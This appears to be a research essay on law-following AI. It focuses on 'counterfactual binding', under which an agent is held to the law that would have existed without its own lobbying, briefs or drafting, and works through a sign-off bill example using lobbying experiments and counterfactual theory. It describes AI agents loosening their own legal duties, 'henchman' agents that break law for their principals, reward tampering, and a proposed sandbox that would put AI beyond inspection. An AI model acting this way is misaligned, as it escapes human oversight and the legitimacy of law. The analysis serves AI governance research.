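# Estimating what legislatures and courts would have done without an AI's influence

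## Why an AI might have to estimate law that was never made

Law-following AI is a proposal for designing AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for someone, such as searching the web, writing software, negotiating purchases and filing documents, often with little supervision. A law-following agent refuses illegal orders. It also refuses to pursue a lawful goal by illegal means, even when its principal (the person or organisation it works for) wants it to. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the main statement of the idea in *Law-Following AI*, a 2025 article in the Fordham Law Review. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which is loyal to its principal and weighs the consequences of breaking the law like any others. A henchman avoids crimes that would probably be discovered, but it breaks the law whenever its principal would benefit on balance.

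The case for the proposal is strongest in government. Immunity rules, indemnities and pardons already weaken the penalties that officials face after the fact, and an AI agent has no fear of prison or disgrace to restrain it. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that the constraint should be law rather than a moral code chosen by the developer, because law comes from a small set of authoritative texts, courts can settle disputes about its meaning, and democratic enactment gives it a legitimacy that no company's list of principles has. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) also rests its argument mainly on the public legitimacy of law and of the institutions that make it.

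All of this assumes that the agent has no part in making the law. If the agent helped write a rule, its obedience to that rule is weaker evidence of restraint, and the agent itself contributed to the public procedure that made the rule legitimate.

### An agent that can change its own rules

Suppose a law stands between an agent and its task. A henchman could break the law if that would help, but a law-following agent has only two options. It can look for a gap in the law, a danger that O'Keefe and colleagues list in their research agenda, or it can help get the law changed. So the more reliably an agent obeys the law, the more it stands to gain from loosening it.

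In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) traces the problem to AI agents being both subject to law and involved in making it. They are in practice subject to law because their actions either comply with it or violate it. They will also produce law by drafting statutes and assisting judges, and to some extent they already do. A municipal government in Brazil used AI to draft legislation in 2023, and some federal judges in the United States have used AI to research cases and draft opinions. When an agent influences the laws that apply to it, Kolt writes, it "will have the opportunity to write its own law". His example is an agent that makes its own online transactions easier by drafting lenient cryptocurrency regulations or enforcing existing ones loosely.

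As evidence that something of the kind already happens, Kolt cites the "constitution" that Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models. The document credits several Claude models alongside five employees, and the models wrote first drafts of some passages. A company's guidance for its product is very different from a statute, so the case proves little about legislatures. But it does show that AIs can influence rules without plotting to, because the people in charge invited the models to contribute. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) comes closer to legislation. It presents legal clauses for AI that AI agents wrote and that human regulators might adopt, refine or reject. One clause would give every AI an encrypted sandbox, a closed-off computing space to which only that AI holds the keys. A legislature that enacted this clause would put part of each AI system beyond human inspection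 at the suggestion of AI systems.

Later in the article, Kolt contrasts this difficulty with internet lawyers' older hope that law could control computer code. If AI agents help write both the code and the law, using law to steer them becomes "dizzyingly circular". One response he discusses is to accept that law and AI will shape each other and to give agents formal legal rights. He warns that agents could then do as corporations did, which gained legal recognition and then bent the law to their own ends. He wants research on how people can keep their say in the legal system, but he does not offer a rule for an individual agent that has just helped loosen its own duties.

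Companies lobby for exemptions and then use them, and no court holds a company to the statute that would have passed if it had not lobbied. AI agents differ from companies in at least two ways. Developers can build a disposition into an agent, which nobody can do with a company. And many agents will run on a handful of underlying models, as Kolt observes, so the agent drafting a bill and the agent helping a judge interpret it may share the same leanings. Together, these differences make a stricter rule for agents than for lobbyists feasible and worth examining, though neither proves that agents should be held to one.

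### What an agent may assume when it predicts a court

O'Keefe and colleagues reach the same problem through the courts. The fourth question in the research agenda of *Law-Following AI* is how an agent should decide whether an action it is considering would be illegal. The agent could rely on its own reading of the law. But an agent that reasons alone may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and could unsettle the legal order by acting on them, and in some cases the law may have no determinate answer. Alternatively, the agent could predict what a court would decide, which ties its conduct to a human authority. In the workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues therefore treat predicting judgments as a crucial task for law-following agents. Prediction has limits too, because many rules that bind the executive branch are unlikely ever to come before a court.

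O'Keefe and colleagues also ask what the agent may assume about its own power to sway the court. They would not let it count on bribing or intimidating judges or jurors, illegally hiding evidence, committing perjury, or persuading the President to grant a pardon. Such means can change how a case ends, but not whether the conduct was legal. They compare the agent to a federal court that must predict how a state's highest court would rule. The federal court could not properly base its prediction on the fact that a swing justice is easy to bribe.

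The list leaves open how to treat lawful advocacy. Bribery, intimidation, perjury and hiding evidence are unlawful, and a pardon forgives an act without making it legal. But a well-argued brief is lawful and does bear on what the law is. Suppose a court would side with the firm in 40 cases out of 100 if the firm's human lawyers wrote the brief, and in 60 if the agent wrote it. An agent that treats as legal whatever a court would more likely than not uphold could then act only if it wrote the brief. The agent's brief might win more often because its argument is right, or because the agent is better at persuading. The reasons for excluding bribery do not settle which of these matters. Testimony before a legislature raises the same problem.

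### Counterfactual binding

One way to close the gap is to change which law limits the AI. The *enacted law* is the statutes and precedents actually in force, whatever influenced them. The *uninfluenced law* is what the law would have been without the AI's influence. Influence here means any effect of the AI's conduct on what a legislature enacts or a court decides, including the effect of honest argument. *Counterfactual binding* is the rule that an AI must obey the uninfluenced law. Under this rule, an AI can still testify and write briefs, and people may benefit from the legal changes it brings about, but those changes don't relax the AI's own duties.

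No published paper appears to work this rule out in full, but machine learning research contains a similar idea. A reinforcement-learning agent acts to raise a numerical reward, and if it learns that reward from people, it can gain by manipulating them. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes a remedy in which the agent pursues the reward its users would have settled on if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent instructed to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still slip in a note of its own, but that note is no evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have held.

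Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent may ignore a real correction from its users because they would not have made it had the agent behaved harmlessly. Similarly, an agent bound by counterfactual law might disregard a statute in force because its own conduct provoked the statute. That would defeat the purpose of law-following AI, so counterfactual binding makes sense only as an addition to the ordinary duty. The agent must obey the enacted law and also refrain from anything the law would have prohibited without the agent's influence.

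Everitt and colleagues also state that the agent can make the estimate only if the process that sets the reward is stable, can be learned, and works the same way in the actual world and the imagined one. A user who corrects a machine many times a day may come close to meeting these conditions. But a legislature votes on a given bill only once or twice, its members watch one another, and nobody can rerun the session without the agent.

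### The sign-off bill

A legislative chamber of 60 members considers a bill that would require a human to sign off before an automated system closes a customer's account. An AI agent that manages accounts for a firm submits testimony on the bill. The chamber then votes, 31 to 29, to add an exemption for routine closures by firms of this type, and passes the amended bill. A tied motion fails in this chamber, so each of the 31 votes was *pivotal*, meaning that the exemption would have failed if that member had voted the other way.

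Later, a customer sues the firm over a closure that was only arguably routine. The agent writes the firm's brief, and the court reads the exemption broadly enough to cover the closure. The agent then has to decide whether it may close another account of the same sort without sign-off.

The AI may do so under the enacted law. Counterfactual binding also requires checking the law that would have been made without the AI's influence, and the answer depends on what exactly one removes. An experiment by Armstrong and colleagues shows how much that choice can matter. A simulated agent has to find out from a parent whether its proper career is banker or doctor, and the two parents may disagree. The designers give the counterfactual version of the agent a default policy of walking straight to the mother, which makes her answer the correct one. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer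 would have been correct instead.

For the bill, one could imagine that the agent had never existed, as in the envelope example. But suppose the chamber took up the bill because customers complained about accounts this agent had closed. Without the agent there would have been no complaints, no bill and no duty of sign-off, so counterfactual binding would leave in place the exemption the agent won for itself. One could also imagine that no AI systems existed, but that means imagining a different legislature in a different economy.

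A narrower meaning avoids both troubles: take out the agent's own contributions to lawmaking, and leave everything else to run. Its contributions are the testimony, the brief, and any drafts or messages to members and their staff. The agent's ordinary business stays in, complaints included, and so does whatever other firms' agents told the chamber, even if they run on the same underlying model. Leaving the rest to run means that people may respond to the agent's silence. The firm might have sent a human lobbyist with much the same argument. (This meaning does invite a dodge, in which one of a firm's agents lobbies and another closes the accounts. The firm in the example has only one.)

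With the testimony gone, the evidence leaves three versions of the uninfluenced law possible. Each is a *candidate law*.

| Candidate law | What the chamber would have done without the testimony | May the agent close the account without sign-off? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Passed the bill with the exemption | Only if the court would have read the exemption broadly without the agent's brief |
| B | Passed the bill without the exemption | No |
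| C | Passed no bill | Yes |

Each is plausible. A holds if the exemption's supporters had their 31 votes before the agent testified, or if the lobbyist would have found them anyway. B holds if the testimony changed a single pivotal vote and the bill had a majority without the exemption. C holds if enough members would have turned against the bill without the exemption to defeat it. C also shows that removing the agent's influence need not make the law stricter, because the testimony that weakened the bill may also have saved it.

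The agent therefore has two things to estimate, one about the chamber and one about the court, and the second matters only under A. The probability that the uninfluenced law permits the closure is

P(C) + P(A) × P(broad reading without the brief, given A).

If the agent assigned probabilities of 0.3 to A, 0.5 to B and 0.2 to C, and gave a broad reading a 0.5 chance, the result would be 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 0.35. These numbers are invented, and finding defensible ones is most of the difficulty. Whether 0.35 would be enough to act on depends on how much legal risk a law-following agent may take, which O'Keefe and colleagues leave open.

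## How influence reaches lawmakers and judges, and how large it is

The probabilities for the three candidate laws were placeholders. To improve on them, the agent needs to know how often conduct like its own changes a vote or a ruling. Most of the evidence is about human conduct. Researchers have measured what happens when lobbyists brief legislators, when constituents phone them, and when law students write Wikipedia articles that judges may read.

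An AI has at least six routes to the law:

- drafting a bill, an amendment or a regulation
- testifying or lobbying
- persuading voters, who may then press their representatives
- writing a party's brief
- serving as a research tool for judges and their staff
- writing commentary, such as articles and case summaries, that courts cite or borrow from

The agent in the sign-off example used testimony and a brief. Drafting changes the words of a law, while lobbying and voter pressure mostly change how many members support it. Testimony can do both, because a witness may suggest an amendment nobody else had thought of.

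### AI systems that draft law

The Brazilian ordinance of 2023 began when Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, gave ChatGPT a 289-character prompt. ChatGPT wrote a bill exempting residents from paying to replace stolen water meters. According to Global Voices' *A Brazilian municipality has approved a bill written by ChatGPT* (2024), the council approved the bill unanimously and the mayor signed it before Rosário revealed that ChatGPT had written it. Rosário told the Associated Press, in remarks that Fox News carried, that the council would not even have voted on the bill if he had revealed this earlier.

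To Vima reported that Rosário deliberately picked a dull subject and expected the bill to pass easily. So ChatGPT supplied the text but probably changed no votes. If Rosário had written the bill himself, the council would most likely have enacted a similar rule in different words, without any suggestions ChatGPT added.

Those additions could matter more when the person giving the instruction leaves the content open. In the simulated assemblies of *Can AI agents make law?*, six families of language models drafted constitutions for AI agents, and the mix of subjects differed by family. One family devoted half of its clauses to cognitive autonomy and expression, while another devoted only 12 per cent. No human legislators could strike clauses out, so the differences might be smaller in a real chamber, but they suggest that the choice of drafting model can affect what a law covers.

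In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that it would use AI to write new laws and revise existing ones, under a new cabinet unit called the Regulatory Intelligence Office. According to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025), the government will build a database of laws, judgments and public services, track how laws affect society, and have AI suggest changes. Dubai Eye reported that the government aims to shorten the legislative process by up to 70 per cent. Because the system would help choose which laws to change as well as how to word them, many amendments would have no human proposal to compare against. That would make it harder to estimate what the law would have been without the AI.

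In the United States, ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration, a presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing, but one staff member recalled that the document it produced there lacked the actual text of the regulation. The department's general counsel wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for review in 30 days, and said about quality, "We want good enough." Another staff member said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which it had not yet published.

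According to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), the Treasury has also reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts the documents, and agencies are developing tools that sort public comments on proposed rules. A sorting tool can affect which objections an official reads, even though it writes no law. None of these accounts compares an AI draft with what the staff would have written unaided, so they don't show how large the influence is.

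### AI in judges' chambers

In October 2025 two federal judges admitted that their staff had used AI to prepare faulty court orders. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use* lists errors including misquoted state law, invented quotations and references to people who had no part in the case. A law school intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT for legal research. A law clerk for Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with drafting, Bloomberg Law reported. Both judges said that the orders had skipped their chambers' usual review, according to Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025), and Neals withdrew his order.

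These cases are a poor guide to how much AI influences courts, because they came to light through glaring errors and withdrawn orders have little effect on the law. If ChatGPT had instead led the intern to a real precedent that an ordinary search would have missed, nobody would have had a reason to complain, and the influence would have stayed in the judgment. The influence that matters for counterfactual binding is mostly of this kind, which is harder to notice. Some judges do disclose it. Kolt cites Judge Newsom's open experiments with using AI to interpret legal texts.

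### Experiments on legislators

To measure influence rather than just document it, researchers have to know what lawmakers would have done without it. In field experiments, they randomly choose which legislators hear a message. The other legislators' behavior shows how the chosen ones would, on average, have behaved if they hadn't heard it.

Some of the measured effects are large. Daniel Bergan's 2009 experiment in New Hampshire tested a volunteer email campaign for a pending bill. Legislators got about three messages each, and the campaign raised votes in favour by 20 percentage points, according to *Writing Your Representatives*, an essay that reviews this evidence. In a later Michigan experiment by Bergan and Richard Cole, constituents phoned randomly chosen state legislators about a specific bill. Being contacted raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage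 points, according to the abstract that Washington Monthly reprinted. Bergan (2015) reports that the effect did not depend on the legislator's party or gender, or on how competitive the district was. Each experiment covered a single bill, so neither shows how much such effects vary between bills.

Professional lobbying did much worse in the four experiments reported in *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023). The researchers worked with three lobbyists in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. The lobbyists gave randomly chosen legislators policy information about bills or budget items that mattered to them, and the researchers counted how many legislators then publicly supported the proposals.

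| Experiment | Who lobbied, and how | Measure of support | Not lobbied | Lobbied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2016) | A veterans' advocate, in person | Cosponsoring a bill | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| 2 (2016) | A college's in-house lobbyist, by email | Tweeting support | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| 3 (2017) | The same lobbyist, by email and post | Tweeting support | 3.4% | 2.4% |
| 4 (2018) | The president of a trade association, by email | Tweeting support | 0% | 0% |

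None of the differences is statistically distinguishable from zero. The fourth experiment provides little evidence either way, because no legislator in it tweeted about the programme.

The first experiment also included a comparison that is important for AI, in which a legislative staffer who worked for the Veterans' Caucus gave the same information to other randomly chosen legislators. These legislators cosponsored 26.7 per cent of the bills in question. Part of the gap came from chance differences in which bills the staffer covered, and after adjusting for them Camp and colleagues estimated the effect at 4 percentage points. An experiment with the same staffer a year earlier had found an effect of about 5 points. The researchers conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

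If that is right, an AI's influence depends heavily on whom it works for. A firm's agent that testifies for an exemption is in the lobbyist's position. A research assistant that a legislature's staff consult every day is closer to the staffer's, even if both run on the same model and give the same facts. Two other experiments that Camp and colleagues summarise fit this reading. Yan found that a phone call from an interest group's employee had no effect, but found some evidence that calls from constituents did. Grose and colleagues found that lobbyists changed legislators' positions when they talked to staff over dinner, but not when they talked to staff in the capitol building.

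These null results don't prove that lobbying does nothing, partly because they are imprecise. The advocate's figure in the first experiment is based on 96 pairs of a legislator and a bill. Treating the pairs as independent gives a margin of error of roughly 7 points, so he may have raised support by as much as 4 points. In a chamber of 60, that would be about two votes, enough to decide the exemption in the sign-off bill.

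The researchers also left out some of the most influential legislators. In the second experiment they excluded a handful of party leaders because the lobbyist had to be sure of reaching them, and in the fourth they excluded chamber leaders and the heads of key committees. A lobbyist who persuades one committee chair might achieve more than one who emails 200 ordinary members. All of the proposals were also already before the legislature when the lobbyists began, so the experiments measure whether lobbying wins legislators' public support for an existing proposal and can't detect a lobbyist's influence on how a proposal is drafted.

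An early test of AI lobbying shows how cheap lobbying attempts could become. In *Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists*, Nay (2023) had a language model decide whether bills in the US Congress were relevant to particular companies and write letters to the sponsors of the relevant bills. The model judged relevance correctly in 75.1 per cent of 485 cases, compared with 70.9 per cent for always answering "not relevant". Its first letter for a drug company endorsed a bill on price negotiation but did not ask for changes that suited the company. Nay had to spell out the company's interests in the instructions and tell the model to hide them before the letter resembled a lobbyist's work. Models have improved so much since then that the letter's quality is no guide to what they can write now. Nay did not measure whether such letters change a legislator's mind.

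### Persuading the public

AI systems have become very good at persuading individuals. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

One person can decide alone to make a donation, but persuasion can change a statute only if the people persuaded care enough to act and live in districts whose members are still undecided. Those members must hear from them before the vote, and the bill must reach a vote. Influence can weaken at each step, and opponents may be using the same systems. So an AI could change many minds without changing any law, especially on a subject as obscure as account closures.

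If a constituent's phone call raises a legislator's probability of support by 12 points, as the Michigan experiment suggests, an agent that persuaded a few of the firm's customers to phone undecided members might help the exemption more than it would by testifying. Counterfactual binding would have to count those calls as part of the agent's contribution to lawmaking, or the agent could escape the rule by having humans deliver its message.

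### The Wikipedia trial

For courts, the best measurement comes from an experiment in Ireland. *Trial by Internet* (Thompson, Flanagan and colleagues, 2022) first reported it, and *User-Generated Content Shapes Judicial Reasoning* (Thompson, Luo and colleagues, 2024) analyses it more fully. The researchers describe it as the first randomised trial, to their knowledge, on any non-procedural aspect of how judges decide.

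Law students and staff wrote Wikipedia articles on 154 Irish Supreme Court decisions, at a time when Wikipedia covered fewer than ten Irish cases. Researchers had matched the decisions in pairs by area of law, year and earlier citations. They published one randomly chosen article from each pair, held back the other, and tracked citations of both groups of decisions until the end of 2020. The 77 decisions without a published article showed what would have happened to the other 77 without one.

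A Wikipedia article raised citations of a decision by about 0.12 a month, or 23 per cent, though this overall result is just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). The effect was much clearer in the High Court, which hears cases first and has the heaviest caseload. Citations there rose by 0.129 a month, to 66 per cent above the earlier average. The researchers found no significant effect in the Court of Appeal or the Supreme Court. They suspect time pressure explains the difference, because the High Court had one judicial assistant for every 76 judgments, while the higher courts had one for every 26.

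The articles also affected wording. Judgments that cited a decision with a published article came to resemble that article more closely than judgments in the comparison group resembled the unpublished articles. The resemblance remained when the researchers removed direct quotations from the articles, although the statistical support for it is weaker than for the High Court citations. Some judges or lawyers apparently used the articles to find cases and also borrowed the students' explanations.

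Irish judicial sources told The Irish Times that the finding did an injustice to the attention High Court judges give their cases, and they questioned the method (*Research suggesting Wikipedia may influence legal reasoning of Irish judges ‘clearly wrong’*, 2022). A High Court judge later co-wrote a longer critique, and the researchers replied in 2025 (Maynooth University, *Colleagues reject judicial criticism of finding*, 2025). The judges' impressions can't settle whether Wikipedia influenced them, because a judge may not know where an assistant or a lawyer found a summary. The researchers could not establish how much of the influence came through lawyers' briefs, because they had no access to the filings. They think some of it came from judges' offices, since the articles increased citations that supported a judge's conclusion but hardly increased citations of cases the judge was setting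 aside.

A better reason for caution is that most of the extra citations were neutral. Of the extra 0.129 High Court citations a month, about 0.108 described the general legal background, and only 0.017 invoked the decision as support for the result. The trial measured which cases judges cited and how they wrote about them, but it did not test whether the articles changed who won. Most of the articles had also been online for less than eight months when the data ended, during a pandemic that reduced the number of judgments.

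Thompson and colleagues note that vLex, a commercial legal database, now uses language models to summarize judgments. If a student's summary can affect the wording of a High Court judgment, an AI-written summary in a professional database presumably can too.

### A starting estimate for the sign-off bill

Attempts to influence legislators seem to vary widely in their effect. Many have no detectable effect, while a few messages from the right people can move support by 10 or 20 points. A single average would hide this variation, so the starting estimate should put most of its weight on no effect and some on a large one. The agent's testimony resembles the lobbyists' briefings more than the constituents' calls, so the agent should start by assuming that it probably changed few votes or none. That favours candidate law A, under which the exemption would have passed anyway.

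But this holds only if somebody else would have proposed the exemption. If the idea came from the agent's testimony, the experiments on legislators are the wrong evidence, because in all of them the proposal existed before the lobbying started. Without the testimony there might have been no amendment to vote on, which leaves B or C. The agent should check where the text came from before it estimates votes. A trade group's letter asking for the same exemption a month earlier would support A far better than any general finding about lobbyists.

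The agent also has to correct for the fact that it is asking only because it got what it wanted. In an invented example, 30 of 100 similar attempts would have succeeded without any testimony, and 5 more succeed because of it. Testimony then changes the outcome in 5 of the 100 attempts, but in 5 of the 35 successes, or one in seven. Whenever testimony sometimes helps and never hurts, it makes the difference in a larger share of successes than of all attempts.

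For the court, the Wikipedia trial supports a higher estimate of influence on the wording of the judgment than on who won. The agent's brief may well have supplied some of the precedents and phrases in the ruling, particularly if the case was heard by a busy court of first instance. It is much less certain that the brief also turned a narrow reading of "routine" into a broad one, because the judge also had the customer's brief. The wording can still matter to the agent, even if the firm would have won this case without it, because a later court will apply it to closures that neither party had in mind.

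## Whether there is a fact about what a legislature would have done

We can never observe whether the chamber would have passed the exemption without the agent's testimony, whereas we can check a rain forecast against the next day's weather. There may be an answer that we can't get the evidence for, or there may be no answer. This matters because counterfactual binding requires the agent to obey the law that would exist without its influence, which assumes that there is exactly one such law.

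### Closest worlds

Philosophers call sentences such as "if the agent had not testified, the exemption would have failed" counterfactuals. The best-known account of what makes them true comes from Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973). Both versions use possible worlds, which are complete ways things might have been. On this account, the sentence is true if the exemption fails in all the worlds where the agent does not testify and as little else as possible differs from the actual world. In those worlds the chamber has the same 60 members, the same customers have complained, and the same bill is under consideration.

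Stalnaker and Lewis disagreed over whether distinct worlds can be equally close, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* explains. Stalnaker ruled out ties, which leaves a single closest world. The exemption either passes in that world or doesn't, so one of "it would have passed" and "it would not have passed" must be true. Logicians call this principle conditional excluded middle. Lewis allowed ties. If the exemption passes in one of the closest worlds and fails in another, he counts both sentences as false, and we can say only that it might have passed and might not have.

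Lewis and Stalnaker disagree about a fair coin that nobody tossed. A world where it was tossed and landed heads seems exactly as close to ours as one where it landed tails. Lewis therefore counts both "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" as false. Stalnaker holds that nothing settles which world is closest, so neither sentence is definitely true, although it is true that one or the other holds.

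Stalnaker's and Lewis's views have different implications for how to word counterfactual binding. The rule could forbid whatever the uninfluenced law would have prohibited, or it could allow only what that law would have permitted. If the law permits everything it doesn't prohibit, these wordings are equivalent on Stalnaker's view. On Lewis's view, a tie makes both "it would have prohibited the closure" and "it would have permitted the closure" false, so the first wording lets the agent close the account and the second doesn't.

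Neither account includes much detail on how to measure closeness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers developed such analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to determine which particular counterfactuals are true have drawn intense criticism. Causal models are more practical. The analyst writes down what each event depends on (a member's vote might depend on the testimony, the party leaders and the member's constituents), removes the testimony, and works out again everything that depended on it, directly or indirectly. This method fits the narrow meaning of influence adopted for the sign-off bill.

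### Chance in the chamber

Suppose that without the testimony 28 members would certainly vote for the exemption, 27 would certainly vote against it, and 5 could go either way. The exemption needs 31 votes, so it needs three of the five. If each of them independently has a 0.4 probability of voting yes, the probability that at least three do is

10(0.4)³(0.6)² + 5(0.4)⁴(0.6) + (0.4)⁵ ≈ 0.32.

These numbers could reflect the agent's ignorance, if all five members had privately made up their minds and a party's confidential vote count would reveal the answer. They could also reflect real chance, if a member's vote depended on which colleague she happened to meet in the corridor. In that case, even someone who knew everything about the chamber on the morning of the hearing could not improve on the estimate of 0.32. An agent that treated the likelier outcome as the uninfluenced law would be ignoring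 a result that had almost one chance in three. A probability distribution over the candidate laws keeps that information.

The agent also knows how the vote went, and it should use this. Suppose the testimony raised each undecided member's probability from 0.4 to 0.6 and put nobody off. A member who voted yes would then have done so anyway with probability 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. Exactly three of the five voted yes, and the exemption needed all three, so the probability that it would have passed without the testimony is (2/3)³, or about 0.30. If two of the three never heard the testimony, even second-hand, the agent can hold their votes fixed, and the probability rises to two-thirds. A list of who attended the hearing could therefore matter more than a better general theory of how legislators vote. (Real members also influence one another, which makes the calculation harder.)

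### Many members and no single intention

A person's settled preferences can sometimes establish what she would have done. If she has ordered tea every morning for 20 years, it's reasonable to say that she would have ordered it yesterday if the café had been open. A legislature has no such preferences of its own. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle made this point in the title of a 1992 article, which called Congress a "they", not an "it". *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) finds a similar view in schools of legal thought that otherwise disagree, from legal realism to modern textualism. They hold that a complex body with many members has no subjective intention about the kind of difficult issue that usually ends up in court.

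Most members probably never considered whether the exemption covers a closure that was only arguably routine, so there may be no fact about what the chamber "would have wanted". Judges also make this complaint about hypothetical legislative intent. But a chamber can pass or reject a bill without having an intention, so the agent should ask how the members would have voted and under what procedure.

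### Majorities that go in a circle

Even complete knowledge of the members' preferences may not be enough to determine what the legislature would have done. Suppose the 60 members form three blocs of 20 and have three options: the bill with the exemption (A), the bill without it (B) and no bill (C).

- Bloc 1 wants sign-off but thinks routine closures should be exempt. It ranks A over B over C.
- Bloc 2 wants strict sign-off and thinks a weakened bill is worse than none. It ranks B over C over A.
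- Bloc 3 opposes regulation but would rather have the exemption if a bill passes. It ranks C over A over B.

A beats B by 40 votes to 20, with the support of blocs 1 and 3. B beats C by the same margin, with the support of blocs 1 and 2, and C beats A by the same margin, with the support of blocs 2 and 3. So whichever option the chamber chooses, two-thirds of its members prefer another. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

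If the chamber votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order decides the result. The result also depends on whether members vote sincerely, for the option they prefer in each vote, or strategically, looking ahead to the final vote.

| First vote | Second vote | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | Winner against C | C | B |
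| B against C | Winner against A | A | C |
| A against C | Winner against B | B | A |

In the first row, for example, sincere members choose A over B and then reject A in favour of C (no bill). Strategic members foresee this, so Bloc 1, which prefers B (the strict bill) to C, votes for B in the first vote, and B then beats C.

Suppose members vote sincerely and the committee chair plans to offer the bill with the exemption first and, if that fails, the strict version. This is the third row, which ends in B. After reading the agent's testimony, the chair instead schedules a vote on the strict bill and then a separate vote on the exemption. This order ends in A, so the testimony has changed the law without changing any member's preferences. Looking for pivotal votes would not reveal its influence, because every vote was 40 to 20. The lobbying experiments by Camp and colleagues would not detect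 this kind of effect either, because they measured only support for proposals.

The problem can be much worse when policies vary along several dimensions, such as which firms a bill covers and how large the fines are. McKelvey (1979) extended his 1976 theorem in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proving that in such settings a chain of majority votes can generally lead from almost any policy to almost any other. He points out that someone who controls the agenda can even reach policies that every member likes less than some available alternative.

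Real legislatures are more predictable than that. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, shows that moving a vote towards the centre of members' preferences is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas probably end near the middle. Shepsle's *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (1979) responds to McKelvey by studying chambers that vote on one dimension at a time. So the agent needs to know the chamber's rules as well as its members' preferences. If the rules let the chair choose the order, the agent also has to estimate what the chair would have done without the testimony.

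### Tests of a sound counterfactual

Political scientists face the same difficulty when they explain a war or a revolution, because they have one case and many possible causes. In *Counterfactuals and Hypothesis Testing in Political Science*, Fearon (1991) says they can either compare the case with other real ones or imagine it without the supposed cause. For the second method, he adopts the philosopher Nelson Goodman's test of *cotenability*. It requires that the background facts an argument relies on could still have been true if the imagined change had occurred.

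Fearon's example is the theory that a widespread faith in attacking first caused the First World War. A critic replied that without this faith the leaders of 1914 would have faced a different strategic problem, which might also have led to war. So one can't remove the faith and keep the rest of 1914 as it was. For the sign-off bill, the agent can keep the promises that members made before the hearing, but not the actual order of votes if the chair chose that order because of the testimony.

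On Fearon's view, we can ask what would have happened without the testimony even if the agent's design made it testify whenever its firm had something at stake. What matters to him is whether removing the cause would also change other things that affect the outcome, not whether the cause had to occur. Virmajoki (2020), in *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals*, makes a similar point with bacteria that double every hour, from 1,000 to 2,000 to 4,000. The growth rule makes it impossible for the third count to be 8,000, but if it had been, the next would clearly have been 16,000.

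Fearon expects small causes, such as a specific policy decision, to pass the test more easily than large ones, such as nationalism. By his reasoning, one witness's testimony should pass more easily than the existence of AI, which is another reason not to define the uninfluenced law by imagining a world without AI.

Philip Tetlock and Aaron Belkin proposed a longer list of tests in 1996, which Virmajoki reviews.

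| Test | Requirement | Result for the sign-off bill |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Specify one cause to change and the outcome of interest | Passes, if the agent removes only the testimony and asks which bill the chamber enacts |
| Cotenability | Use principles that are consistent with the change and with one another | Fails if the estimate treats the chair as open to persuasion but keeps the order the testimony persuaded him to choose |
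| Minimal rewrite | Alter as few well-established facts as possible | Passes, since only one hearing starts differently |
| Theoretical consistency | Link cause and effect through well-established theory | Uncertain, since sincere and strategic voting lead to different laws |
| Statistical consistency | Agree with well-established statistical findings | Fails if the estimate has one witness swinging 30 of the 60 votes, far more than any of the experiments found |
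| Projectability | Use principles that also make correct predictions about other real cases | Open until someone tries the same method on other bills |

The clarity test is harder to meet than it looks, because the testimony could be missing for many reasons. Virmajoki illustrates the problem with oatmeal. If the kitchen had no oatmeal because nobody had gone shopping, there would have been no bread either, but if the children had eaten the oatmeal, there would have been bread for breakfast. Virmajoki proposes removing the oatmeal "surgically" and ignoring whatever follows only from the strangeness of its disappearance. For the bill, this means counting the human lobbyist the firm would have sent instead, but not an investigation by the firm into why its agent had fallen silent.

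Scholars disagree about the theoretical test. Tetlock and Belkin were disturbed that each school of thought could produce counterfactuals to suit itself. This does not trouble Virmajoki, who would map the possible histories that each credible theory allows instead of looking for the one true alternative. A list of candidate laws is a small version of such a map. Still, Tetlock and Belkin had reason to worry, since people often choose counterfactuals that suit them. The political scientist Jack Levy notes that leaders defend their policies by stressing how disastrous the alternatives would have been. An agent working for the firm is similarly tempted to conclude that the exemption would have passed anyway.

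### Questions too far from the data

An estimate can satisfy the logical tests and still have almost no evidence behind it. King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, give the example of estimating how far a US president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and then if it rose by 200. A statistical model fitted to American data will produce an estimate for both, but the second comes almost entirely from the model's assumptions. Its margin of error doesn't reflect this, because the margin is calculated as if the model were correct.

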